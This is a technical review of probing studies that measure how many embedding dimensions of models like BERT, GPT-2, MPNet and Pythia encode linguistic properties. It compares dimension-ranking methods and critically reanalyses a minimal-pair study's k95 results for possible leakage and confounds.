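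The choice of q affects how well the probe performs on small subsets. Poisson sampling includes each dimension independently with its own probability. If all the probabilities were one half, nearly every subset would have between 340 and 430 dimensions, and the probe would almost never train on a subset of ten. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the subset's size, with all sizes equally likely, and then draws its members. On random sets of ten dimensions, probes trained with conditional Poisson sampling averaged 0.04 normalized mutual information, compared with −0.18 for those trained with Poisson sampling.

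Sharing weights across subsets makes a probe perform worse. Stańczak and colleagues measured how much worse by retraining a separate linear probe for each subset. They used word vectors from multilingual BERT and six properties, each in a different language, such as Polish tense and Arabic case. For each size below 768, they drew 100 random subsets. Because the subsets were not ranked, the differences come from the probes alone. The shared probe in the table uses conditional Poisson sampling.

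| Random dimensions | Shared, mutual information | Retrained, mutual information | Shared, accuracy (%) | Retrained, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 55 | 58 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 65 | 75 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 72 | 80 |
| 250 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 83 | 89 |
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 90 | 93 |
| 768 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 93 | 94 |

Retrained probes averaged 75 percent accuracy with 50 dimensions, while the shared probe reached only 72 percent with 100. A curve drawn with the shared probe would therefore make the same property look spread across more dimensions. The gap in mutual information between the two kinds of probe is widest at 100 dimensions.

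Across the study's 29 combinations of language and property, the shared probe averaged much higher mutual information than an ordinary linear probe with zeroed inputs (0.04 against −0.28 with ten dimensions, and 0.54 against 0.24 with 250). The Gaussian probe's mutual information fell sharply with larger sets of dimensions, yet with 50 dimensions it was the most accurate of the three, at 80 percent compared with 73 for the shared probe and 59 for the zeroed one. Which probe gives the best curve therefore depends on whether the vertical axis shows accuracy or mutual information.

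### Pruning and exact search

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* introduces two more methods. One, adaptive thresholding, trains an elastic-net probe on a large pool of dimensions, keeps the k with the largest absolute weights, and retrains on them. It repeats this with smaller and smaller k, so one sweep produces the whole curve. Retraining partly solves the problem of dimensions that are copies of each other, because when some copies are dropped, their weight shifts to those that remain.

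Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set at each k separately, so a larger set need not contain the smaller one. In the four-dimensional example, it could choose dimension 1 for k = 1 and dimensions 3 and 4 for k = 2. The classifier is a support vector machine with at most k non-zero weights. This type of linear classifier penalizes examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. A cutting-plane algorithm computes a lower limit on the loss that holds for every possible set, and tightens it round by round. When the limit equals the loss of the best set found so far, no other set can have a lower loss.

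The guarantee applies only to the training loss at one strength of the L2 penalty, not to held-out accuracy. To save time, the search also covered only the 50 dimensions with the largest mean differences, which would normally exclude a suppressor like dimension 4. The search had a 60-second limit, and for larger k it often reached that limit before finding a proof.

### How the rankings compare on real models

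The same study compared several rankings on seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probes detected more than 100 features, such as past tense or whether a text is Python code. They used units inside the feed-forward layers as inputs, not coordinates of a sentence embedding. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

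| Ranking | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The F-statistic and the mean difference scored nearly the same, so correcting for the spread of each dimension made almost no difference here. Ranking by probe weights scored worst at k = 1 and best at k = 8, where it beat the optimal search, which had a smaller pool and a time limit.

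All these scores are within about two points of each other at each k, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* recommends mean difference when speed matters. But where the curve is nearly flat, a small difference in score between two rankings corresponds to a large difference in the number of dimensions needed. Mean difference needed eight dimensions to reach 0.890, while L1 weights needed five.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares ranking dimensions individually with an exhaustive search over sets of them. Its dimensions come from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. On synthetic data, ranking the features by their individual F1 scores led to almost the same best score as trying every set, but required more features. On realistic data, the method that needed the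 fewest features was individual F1 ranking for one type of autoencoder and sparse logistic regression for another.

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) ranked BERT's dimensions in several ways and trained an unpenalized linear classifier to recognize parts of speech from the top 30, 50, 70 or 100. To reach 95 percent accuracy, the classifier needed 30 dimensions when they were ranked by L2 weights, 50 by L1 weights and 70 by mean difference. It needed 100 when they were ranked by how often their high values coincided with a given part of speech.

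Fan, Dalvi and colleagues argue that a linear classifier favors rankings that come from a linear classifier, so they don't conclude that L2 weights give the best ranking. They propose to judge a ranking by its agreement with the others. Their overlap score is the number of dimensions that two top lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list. Mean difference had the highest average score at 0.27, followed by elastic-net weights at 0.26, L2 weights at 0.18 and the Gaussian method at 0.09. Two random lists would score about 0.02.

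Agreement between ranking methods is a doubtful test of their quality when several sets of dimensions carry the same information. Greedy selection skips dimensions that nearly duplicate those already chosen, so its list will differ from one that includes them all, but that doesn't make it a worse set. Methods can also agree because they share the same weakness.

### Crossing probes with rankings

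Researchers usually use the same probe to rank the dimensions and to plot the curve. Antverg and Belinkov objected that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. Accuracy can be high despite badly chosen dimensions if the probe is strong, or low despite well-chosen ones if it is weak.

To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, they paired a linear probe and a Gaussian probe with each of seven rankings. Three rankings came from elastic-net weights, Gaussian greedy selection and mean difference. Three more reversed those lists, putting the supposedly worst dimensions first, and the seventh was random. They drew all fourteen curves up to k = 150 in 156 configurations, each a combination of language, grammatical attribute and layer of multilingual BERT. The configurations covered nine languages, 13 attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12, and used word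 vectors, as most of this literature does.

In almost half of the configurations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. The remaining configurations showed two other patterns. In one, beyond a certain k, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even reversed dimensions than the linear probe was with its own top-ranked ones. In the other, the Gaussian probe failed early, sometimes doing worse than always guessing the most common class, and the linear probe was more accurate than it even when the linear probe used random or reversed dimensions.

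With ten dimensions, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear probe for six of the seven rankings, and with 50 or 150 dimensions for five. Anyone who compared only the two standard curves would have concluded instead that one method had found better dimensions. Some of the Gaussian probe's lead seems to come from memorization. Antverg and Belinkov also trained the probes on a control task that gave each word a random label, and calculated selectivity by subtracting the control accuracy from the real one. The linear probe had higher selectivity in every configuration once k was large enough. Many of the cases where the Gaussian probe did exceptionally well involved parts of speech, where memorizing common function words helps a lot.

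Rankings can be compared fairly only when the probe is the same. With few dimensions, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than using its own, but as k grew, its own ranking became the better one. The four-dimensional example shows the same crossover. Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons the Gaussian ranking falls behind: its greedy algorithm examines a smaller share of the possible sets as k grows, and it neglects informative dimensions that aren't Gaussian. The mean-difference ranking usually came third, but it did better in their separate test of which dimensions the model itself uses.

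In every configuration, the three rankings shared more dimensions than random lists would. Two random lists of 100 dimensions out of 768 would share 13 on average, and three would share fewer than two. In most cases, the largest overlap was between linear weights and mean difference.

### The curve as a lower bound

Each point on an accuracy curve is the accuracy of one probe using one set of k dimensions. The best probe on the best set of k dimensions would be at least as accurate, so apart from sampling error the curve is a lower bound on the accuracy achievable with k dimensions. For a fixed baseline, k95 is therefore an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed to reach the threshold.

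A curve gives only an upper bound on how many dimensions the probe needs. If eight dimensions reach 95 percent of the baseline, eight are enough, even if the ranking was crude. A curve that needs 300 is harder to interpret, because the property may be dispersed, or the ranking may have put near-copies at the top and a suppressor near the end. The evidence for a dispersed property is stronger when several different rankings all give slow curves.

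You can tighten the bound by drawing a curve for each ranking and taking the highest accuracy at every k. In the four-dimensional example, this gives 84.1, 91.6, 95.6 and 95.6 percent, the best possible values at all four sizes. On real data, you have to choose among rankings using validation sentences, then measure accuracy on a separate test set. Otherwise, the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to be too high, and the combined curve may exceed the accuracy the dimensions can achieve.

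## Minimal-pair experiments on sentence embeddings

Most of the ranking comparisons above used vectors for single words, or units inside a language model. Karwa and Singh plotted curves for sentence embeddings and reported k95 for nine linguistic properties in three encoders. Their data are minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one property and are otherwise as alike as possible. In BERT, six of the nine properties needed fewer than 20 of the 768 dimensions. Karwa and Singh concluded that the information is "concentrated in a relatively small subset of embedding dimensions". This conclusion fits some of their results well, but others have a more ordinary explanation.

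### The sentence pairs

Karwa and Singh had a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write 1,000 pairs for each property, in batches of 100 to keep the cost down. The prompt contained a description of the property and a few examples, such as "The box is on the counter" paired with "The box is not on the counter" for negation. They call the dataset LDSP-10, for linguistically distinct sentence pairs. It has a control set of unrelated sentences and nine sets in which the two sentences differ as follows:

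- definiteness: a definite or an indefinite article (*the* or *a*)
- factuality: how true the structure of the sentence implies its content to be
- intensifier: the degree of emphasis
- negation: the word *not*
- polarity: an antonym that reverses the meaning
- quantity: an exact number or a grouping word
- synonym: one word or its synonym
- tense: present or past
- voice: active or passive

This design is useful because both classes contain the same topics in the same proportions. For example, each sentence about a box on a counter has one version in each class. In ordinary text, past-tense sentences might come mostly from novels and present-tense ones from manuals, so a probe could learn to recognize novels instead of tense.

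Karwa and Singh tested whether the edits change embeddings in distinguishable ways. They subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other and trained a classifier to identify, from the difference, which of the ten sets the pair came from. The classifier was right 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and did poorly only on the control and synonym sets.

The probe used for the accuracy curves has a harder task because it classifies one sentence at a time by which side of the pair it came from. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, which is consistent with a test set of 400 sentences, a fifth of the 2,000 in each dataset.

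### The EDI score

Karwa and Singh mean-pooled the token vectors of three models: BERT, GPT-2 (an older OpenAI model that reads text from left to right) and MPNet (a later relative of BERT). They then ranked the dimensions for each property by a weighted sum,

EDI = 0.6 × Wilcoxon + 0.2 × mutual information + 0.2 × recursive feature elimination.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the 1,000 within-pair differences in one dimension, ranks them by absolute size, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. Its p-value is small if the dimension shifts consistently in one direction. Recursive feature elimination trains a classifier on all the dimensions, drops the least useful, and repeats until 25 are left.

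The Wilcoxon test and mutual information make up 80 percent of the EDI score's weight, and both score each dimension by itself. Like the other one-at-a-time rankings, the EDI ranking can therefore put near-copies at the top and suppressors at the bottom.

The Wilcoxon part also evaluates dimensions by their differences within pairs, although the probe classifies single sentences. Suppose dimension A rises by 0.2 on average from one partner to the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs, and dimension B rises by 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A rises in 98 percent of pairs and B in 84 percent, so the test ranks A higher. But if both dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, a probe gets 54 percent accuracy from A and 69 percent from B. Subtracting one partner from the other cancels the effects of topic and wording, but those effects remain in the single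 sentences the probe classifies.

A high EDI score does not imply a low k95 either. In BERT, dimension 180 scores a perfect 1.0 for definiteness, which Karwa and Singh expected because nearly every English sentence contains an article. Yet definiteness needs 25 dimensions, while factuality, whose best dimension scores 0.974, needs four.

### Baselines and k95

With a logistic regression probe and dimensions added in EDI order, Karwa and Singh obtained these results:

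| Property | BERT baseline (%) | BERT k95 | GPT-2 baseline (%) | GPT-2 k95 | MPNet baseline (%) | MPNet k95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 99.75 | 4 | 100.00 | 1 | 99.75 | 16 |
| Polarity | 97.75 | 8 | 99.75 | 28 | 98.50 | 6 |
| Quantity | 100.00 | 9 | 99.75 | 8 | 99.50 | 20 |
| Negation | 99.25 | 11 | 98.50 | 6 | 97.50 | 26 |
| Tense | 99.75 | 11 | 99.50 | 76 | 99.25 | 17 |
| Intensifier | 99.25 | 19 | 100.00 | 4 | 90.00 | 347 |
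| Definiteness | 94.50 | 25 | 95.75 | 1 | 90.00 | 1 |
| Voice | 100.00 | 30 | 100.00 | 1 | 91.75 | 263 |
| Synonym | 74.00 | 392 | 63.00 | 26 | 60.25 | 7 |
| Control | 52.00 | 1 | 47.25 | 1 | 48.00 | 1 |

Karwa and Singh write that most properties needed fewer than 12 dimensions. Excluding the control, this holds for five of nine properties in BERT and six in GPT-2, but only three in MPNet, including synonym.

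Factuality, polarity, quantity and negation each take fewer than 30 dimensions in all three encoders. But voice takes 30 dimensions in BERT, one in GPT-2 and 263 in MPNet, and intensifier takes 19, 4 and 347 respectively. So voice can at most be called focal in GPT-2 and dispersed in MPNet, not a focal or dispersed property of English sentences in general.

Even that may be too strong for MPNet. Each of its slow curves comes from a single ranking, which may be a poor one. The probe may also be partly responsible. Logistic regression software usually penalizes squared weights by default, and the penalty has more effect when an encoder's coordinates are small, because the weights must then be large. Under a strong penalty, the probe weights each dimension roughly by its mean difference and makes little use of correlations. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit MPNet's lower baselines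 for intensifier and voice.

### Two sets with nothing to find

The control set's k95 of 1 is uninformative for BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet because all three baselines are at chance. In GPT-2, the probe had to score only 44.9 percent to meet the k95 threshold.

Karwa and Singh point out that the labels 0 and 1 have no meaning in the synonym set, because swapping the sentences in any pair would leave the data just as consistent. They give this as the reason the BERT curve rises slowly.

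But meaningless labels should produce a baseline of about 50 percent, and BERT's baseline is 74 percent. With 400 test sentences, the standard error at chance is 2.5 points, so BERT's baseline is almost ten standard errors too high. The best BERT dimension for synonym also has an EDI score of 0.875, close to the best score for intensifier, 0.891. In the control set, where the Wilcoxon test found no significant difference between the dimensions, the top score was 0.368.

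The order of the synonym pairs therefore can't be entirely arbitrary. Gemini may tend to write the plainer word first, or it may have repeated the same pair in the same order in many batches. Karwa and Singh mention that repetitive output was hard to avoid.

Synonymy is a relation between two sentences, and nothing in a single sentence shows that it has a partner with the same meaning, so the probe picked up something other than synonymy. Any comparison between focal and dispersed properties should therefore exclude the k95 values of 392, 26 and 7.

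### Concentrated or merely repeated

A low k95 does not show whether the other dimensions lack the information or repeat it. Karwa and Singh ran two further relevant tests. In the first, they trained a probe on the 100 dimensions with the lowest EDI scores. In the second, they trained a probe on the 25 top-ranked dimensions for each of the other nine sets. The table gives the result for the lowest 100 and the best result from the other nine sets.

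| Property | BERT, other set's 25 (%) | BERT, lowest 100 (%) | GPT-2, other set's 25 (%) | GPT-2, lowest 100 (%) | MPNet, other set's 25 (%) | MPNet, lowest 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 96.50 | 59.75 | 99.75 | 68.00 | 88.75 | 48.25 |
| Polarity | 89.50 | 55.75 | 83.00 | 47.00 | 95.75 | 69.00 |
| Quantity | 90.25 | 64.25 | 93.00 | 68.75 | 85.25 | 50.25 |
| Negation | 91.00 | 58.00 | 94.75 | 54.50 | 89.00 | 60.25 |
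| Tense | 91.50 | 46.25 | 75.25 | 45.00 | 84.25 | 52.00 |
| Intensifier | 85.50 | 51.50 | 96.00 | 58.25 | 68.25 | 42.00 |
| Definiteness | 84.25 | 54.25 | 94.00 | 50.00 | 67.50 | 40.00 |
| Voice | 84.00 | 52.00 | 99.00 | 53.25 | 62.25 | 38.75 |
| Synonym | 61.75 | 46.25 | 53.50 | 35.75 | 56.50 | 42.25 |
| Control | 53.25 | 45.75 | 54.50 | 44.00 | 51.75 | 41.25 |

The 100 lowest-ranked dimensions did badly everywhere, which Karwa and Singh take as support for the EDI score. This result shows that the ranking puts weak dimensions at the bottom, but the test leaves out the more than 600 dimensions between those 100 and the few at the top.

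The borrowed dimensions fill part of the gap. Karwa and Singh read these results as evidence that high-scoring dimensions are specific to their property, since borrowed dimensions generally did worse than the property's own. But in GPT-2, 25 dimensions borrowed from another set passed the 95 percent threshold for five of the eight properties other than synonym and control. In BERT and MPNet, they did so for one.

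GPT-2's definiteness result is the clearest case. The full probe scores 95.75 percent, and the property looks as focal as possible, with a k95 of 1. Yet the top dimensions for other properties also exceeded the threshold of 91 percent on definiteness: those for intensifier scored 94.00 percent, those for factuality 93.25 and those for synonym 92.75. Either many dimensions of GPT-2 carry information about the article, or the same few dimensions rank highly for almost every property. Either way, the ranking has not found dimensions specific to definiteness.

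BERT's tense information is redundant and much less concentrated than a k95 of 11 suggests. The best borrowed dimensions came from the control set, which has no property to rank by, so their order should be close to arbitrary. Even so, 25 of them reached 91.5 percent, about three points below the 94.8 percent threshold that 11 well-chosen dimensions pass. The top ten dimensions for tense and the top ten for control have none in common.

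Karwa and Singh also draw a semantic conclusion from the borrowed dimensions. In BERT, the best dimensions for polarity came from negation, which makes sense because both properties reverse the meaning of a sentence. The same was true in MPNet, where accuracy was 95.75 percent. But the best donor for polarity in GPT-2 was quantity, and the best donor for negation in BERT was tense. With nine donors for each property, some plausible matches will occur by chance. A control set also beat all eight real properties on tense, so the matches are weak evidence for a semantic conclusion.

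The best evidence for a focal property is definiteness in MPNet. One dimension reached at least 85.5 percent accuracy, while the most successful 25 of the top dimensions for other properties reached 67.5 percent.

### Sentence length and telltale words

Minimal pairs control for topic, but some edits change the number of words. Negation adds *not*, an intensifier usually adds a word such as *very*, and a passive with an agent adds two words, as when "The chef cooked the meal" becomes "The meal was cooked by the chef." A dimension that tracks sentence length will therefore differ between the classes, even if it has nothing to do with voice.

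Some encoders have a dimension that tracks text length. *SPARTA* (2025) correlated each of the 768 dimensions of the sentence encoder SONAR with the number of tokens in 790 texts. One dimension had a correlation of −0.956, while 100 randomly chosen dimensions had an average absolute correlation of 0.20. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) used 4,410 examples to test another embedding model and found no strong correlation with length in any of its 368 dimensions. Neither result is about BERT, GPT-2 or MPNet, so it is unknown whether a length dimension helped Karwa and Singh's probes.

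The Gaussian model can be used to estimate how much sentence length could help a probe. If sentence lengths within a class have a standard deviation of 1.5 words, a passive that adds two words has d = 1.33, and length alone gives 75 percent accuracy. Negation, which adds one word, gives 63 percent. Length could therefore raise the start of a curve, but GPT-2 reached at least 95 percent on voice with one dimension. Length alone would give that accuracy only if the standard deviation were 0.6 words or less, which is unlikely even for the repetitive output of a language model. Length may have lowered these k95 values, but it probably doesn't explain them.

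Comparing only sentences of equal length rules out length as an explanation for a probe's success. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested three probes that estimate how many propositions a sentence contains. Token count correlated better with the human annotation (0.810) than two of the three probes did. On pairs of equal length, where token count can't distinguish the sentences, the probes still picked the right one 67 to 71 percent of the time. To test negation this way, you could replace *not* with a neutral adverb, pairing "The box is not on the counter" with "The box is now on the counter".

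Vocabulary is a bigger problem than length, because in most of these sets the edit always involves the same few words. A probe for negation only needs to detect *not*, and one for tense can do well by telling *was* from *is*. Conneau and colleagues' tense task guards against this by using different verb forms for training and testing. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) does something similar with near-minimal pairs for phrases like "day to day". If a noun appears in the training set, no sentence in the test set contains it.

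Separate vocabularies would be unsuitable for testing negation, since English usually negates a sentence with *not*. Without them, though, the curve shows how many dimensions a probe needs to detect a particular word in a short sentence, which is a narrower question than how the encoder represents negation.

The shortness matters because mean pooling makes the vector for *not* a seventh of the average in a seven-word sentence but only a twenty-eighth in a 28-word one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this dilution in left-to-right models, using pairs of texts that differ only at the end. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the earlier vectors are identical and cancel. Over 5,030 items, the difference between the averaged vectors was almost exactly the difference between the final vectors divided by the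 number of tokens.

Longer sentences would therefore tend to have weaker signals and probably need more dimensions. In BERT and MPNet, the edit can also change the vectors of the surrounding words, so the dilution may not be as exact.

Left-to-right processing may also help explain why a probe needs only one dimension of GPT-2's embeddings to detect definiteness. In GPT-2, the first token's vector depends on that token alone. If one sentence in a pair begins with *The* and the other with *A*, the first token contributes one of two fixed vectors to the average. This gives the probe an unusually clean signal, which weakens only as the sentence gets longer. In BERT, the vector for *The* varies with the rest of the sentence.

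### Scores below chance

Six of the 30 scores for probes trained on the lowest 100 dimensions are more than three standard errors below 50 percent, which is about what uninformative dimensions should give. The lowest is 35.75 percent, for synonym in GPT-2. A probe that is reliably worse than guessing must have learned something from the training sentences that is reversed in the test sentences.

Minimal pairs can easily cause this. If you randomly split 2,000 sentences into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing, without keeping partners together, about 80 percent of the test sentences will have a partner in the training set that is nearly identical but has the opposite label. A probe that has memorized the training sentence will incorrectly assign the same label to the test sentence.

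In two studies of language models' internal vectors, probes scored much lower when paired examples could be split between the training and test sets. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a probe to identify which replies people had preferred, using two replies to each request. The probe scored 21.75 percent when 74 percent of the test replies had their paired reply in the training set, and 54.9 percent when Kirin kept pairs together. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, used question-answering examples in two versions, one of which contradicted what the model had learned in training. At one layer, accuracy was 24.4 percent with the versions split at random and 56 percent with them kept together.

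Splitting the pairs between the training and test sets would explain the synonym scores, since synonym partners are near-copies with no strong signal to tell them apart. It explains the control set less well, because the partners there are unrelated sentences. Having one in the training set should not lower the score, yet the lowest 100 dimensions scored 45.75, 44.00 and 41.25 percent. The explanation also fits poorly with the results for the full-vector probe, which has the most capacity to memorize but scored above chance on the synonym set in all three encoders.

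Another kind of leak fits the control scores better. Suppose Karwa and Singh computed the EDI scores from all 2,000 sentences, including the 400 later used for testing. The lowest-ranked dimensions would then have almost no difference between the classes over the whole set. If such a dimension has a mean difference of +0.02 in the training sentences, the test sentences must have a difference of −0.08 to cancel it, because there are a quarter as many. The probe learns the +0.02 and gets the test sentences wrong.

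With 100 independent dimensions whose overall mean difference is exactly zero, a probe that weights each dimension by its training difference would be right only about 33 percent of the time. Real dimensions are correlated and their differences aren't exactly zero, so scores between 35 and 46 percent are plausible. If this explanation is right, the full-vector control probes should score about 50 percent, because they involve no selection. They scored 52.00, 47.25 and 48.00 percent.

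Chance imbalance between the classes could also lower accuracy slightly. If a random split puts slightly more sentences of one class in the training set, the test set has slightly more of the other, so a probe that guesses the more common training class will be wrong more often than right. With these numbers, accuracy would drop by about two points on average, far too little to explain 35.75 percent.

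Both leaks are inferences from the scores. The published pseudocode takes the finished ranking as an input, so it doesn't show whether the ranking came from the training sentences or from all of them. The code that split the sentences and computed the EDI scores would settle this, as would a rerun that keeps paired sentences together and ranks on training sentences only.

Neither leak is likely to have changed k95 much for the strongest properties. With 1,000 sentences per class, the sampling error of a mean difference is at most about 0.045 standard deviations, so including the test sentences can hardly reorder dimensions whose differences are near 1. Splitting pairs would mainly hurt probes with many dimensions, which can memorize more. This would lower the baseline and therefore the threshold, making k95 too small, but baselines of 99 or 100 percent can have lost at most a point this way.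 The k95 values for intensifier and voice in MPNet are less certain, because their baselines are 90.00 and 91.75 percent and a corrected threshold could be several points higher. The curves are nearly flat near the threshold, so reaching a higher one could take many more dimensions.

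## Curves from annotated text

Before Karwa and Singh, researchers drew most of their curves from ordinary text in which people or automatic taggers had labelled every word. Much of it comes from treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated sentences. The sentences vary in length and use thousands of different words, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting *not*. But the classes no longer share the same topics, and most of the results concern word vectors because the labels usually belong to words. Only two of the six main studies, which date from 2018 to 2023, probed anything as long as a sentence.

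The studies also differ in which dimensions the probe can select. Some use a single layer, which has 768 dimensions in BERT. Others join the vectors of all 13 layers (the input embeddings and twelve transformer layers) into one vector of 9,984 dimensions.

### Open and closed word classes

Open word classes, such as nouns and verbs, readily take in new members, while closed classes, such as articles and conjunctions, don't. In a 2018 study, Dalvi and colleagues found that closed classes take far fewer dimensions than open ones. They probed single words using both layers of a recurrent translation network, about 2,000 dimensions in all. For each class, they counted how many of the highest-weighted dimensions make up a quarter of the probe's total absolute weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen each. Question adverbs such as *when*, German postpositions and the full stop took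 fewer than ten, and the names of months took a couple.

Durrani and colleagues found the same split in four later models, again probing word by word but selecting dimensions from all layers. The word *to* and interjections needed few dimensions, and plural proper nouns needed many.

Vocabulary probably explains much of this. To recognize a question adverb, a probe only has to pick out a handful of words, and one dimension can respond to that many. In the translation network, the ten words with the highest values on one dimension were nine months and *presidential*. Another dimension responded to *no*, *not*, *nothing* and *nor*. Nouns number in the thousands and have much less in common. The same reasoning fits the definiteness results from minimal pairs, where the probe had to tell *the* from *a*.

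An open class may also correspond to several categories inside the model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a unit in a Pythia model that responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. Another unit responds to passive verbs and the prepositions next to them. A probe for verbs then needs several dimensions because the model represents different kinds of verb separately. A single property spread over many dimensions could produce the same curve, but checking which units are active together can help distinguish the two cases. For example, the same models have separate units for different kinds of athlete, and only one of them is active for any given athlete.

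One weakness of counting dimensions by weight is that a quarter of the weight doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. The L1 penalty may also make rare classes look focal, because extra weights for a rare label barely improve the probe's overall fit. This could affect interjections, which are rare in most text. But Dalvi and colleagues also found determiners focal, and those are very common, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

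It is unclear whether these probes use any information beyond the identity of the word. A lookup table that gives each English word its most frequent part of speech is right 91.6 percent of the time. The probe on the full translation vector reached 93.5 percent. Retrained on the top fifth of the dimensions, it reached 91.2 percent, which is well above 95 percent of the full-vector accuracy but slightly worse than the lookup table.

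The evidence from BERT is better. Like Antverg and Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues ran a control task that gives each word a random label. Cutting the vector from 9,984 dimensions to the top 400 lowered control accuracy from 81.6 to 64.2 percent, but part-of-speech accuracy only from 96.0 to 95.9 percent. The 400 dimensions therefore carry some information about part of speech that doesn't depend on the word's exact identity.

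### Lexical and syntactic tasks

Durrani and colleagues compared four tasks in which the probe labels every word. Part-of-speech tagging and semantic tagging are mainly lexical. Semantic tagging marks a word as a location, an organization or an event, for example. Chunking and supertagging are syntactic. Chunking marks a word's place in its phrase, such as the beginning of a verb phrase. Supertagging gives each word a detailed label for its syntactic role and comes close to parsing the whole sentence.

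The table shows how many dimensions, chosen from all layers, a retrained probe needed to come within half a point of its baseline. ELMo is a recurrent network that predates BERT, and XLNet is a transformer trained to predict words in varying orders.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer version of ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
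| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| Supertagging | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |
| **All dimensions** | **9,984** | **9,984** | **7,168** | **3,072** |

Supertagging took between 2.8 and 5.5 times as many dimensions as part-of-speech tagging. Its larger number of labels, hundreds compared with about 45, may contribute to this difference. Every label gets places near the top of the ranking, so a longer list of labels pushes some useful dimensions further down.

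Chunking helps answer the objection. It has only about two dozen labels, fewer than part-of-speech tagging, yet it needed at least twice as many dimensions in every model. Something about phrase structure seems to need a larger budget.

The number of labels probably still matters. Dalvi and colleagues' 2018 study also used fine-grained tags for French and German, such as "verb, future, third person singular". A probe retrained on the top tenth of the translation network's dimensions kept 95 to 98 percent of its baseline accuracy on ordinary parts of speech in English, French and German, but 91 percent on the fine-grained tags in German and 84 percent in French. The fine-grained tags are no more syntactic than parts of speech, but there are more of them.

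The gap between lexical and syntactic tasks also shrinks under a different stopping rule. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, ran the same four tasks on BERT and XLNet, again with single words and all layers, but stopped at 97 percent of the baseline. XLNet needed 280 dimensions for parts of speech, 290 for semantic tags, 660 for chunking and 690 for supertagging. BERT needed 290, 330, 750 and 330 respectively. Supertagging in BERT took as many dimensions as semantic tagging and less than half as many as chunking. Only chunking needed clearly more dimensions than both lexical tasks in both models and both studies.

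The useful dimensions also come from different layers. In XLNet and the transformer version of ELMo, Durrani and colleagues found that the dimensions useful for parts of speech came mostly from lower layers and those useful for supertagging from higher layers. In BERT, the useful dimensions came from every layer, though the final layers contributed most to supertagging. A curve drawn from one layer may therefore make syntax look more or less focal, depending on the layer.

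### Whole sentences

Some of the smallest budgets in this literature come from sentence-level tasks. In the 2020 study, Dalvi and colleagues applied their 97 percent rule to seven tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding. In every task except sentiment, the model reads a pair of texts together.

| Task | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 10 | 20 |
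| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 30 | 70 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict the other? (MNLI) | 30 | 90 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 40 | 20 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 190 | 170 |
| How similar in meaning are two sentences? (STS-B) | 290 | 300 |
| Does one text imply the other? (RTE) | 320 | 400 |

Dalvi and colleagues suggest that labelling words takes more capacity than labelling sentences because the model has to store knowledge about every word, whereas it can condense a sentence's features into a few high-level ones. They may be right, but their comparison can't establish this, because the word vectors came from the models as released, while the sentence vectors were those of the special marker token in models they had first fine-tuned on the task in question.

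Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights until a simple classifier on the marker token gives the right answer, so the answer should be easy to find afterwards. The seven tasks also have at most three classes, except for STS-B, where the output is a score.

The size of the training sets also points to fine-tuning. MRPC, STS-B and RTE have fewer than 10,000 training examples each, and the other four tasks have more than 60,000. Only the three small tasks needed hundreds of dimensions. MNLI and RTE are almost the same task, yet BERT needed 30 dimensions for MNLI and 320 for RTE. More fine-tuning may have concentrated the answer in fewer dimensions, or the probe may have estimated its weights better with more data. Neither explanation has much to do with how a sentence encoder that hasn't been fine-tuned stores a linguistic property.

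Sentence tasks also needed more layers. Dalvi and colleagues looked for the lowest layer at which the vectors from that layer and all earlier ones came within one percent of the baseline. In BERT, the word tasks needed fewer than six of the 13 layers on average, while the sentence tasks needed 11.6. This is partly because BERT's marker token starts with the same vector for every sentence and can only pick up information about the sentence in later layers.

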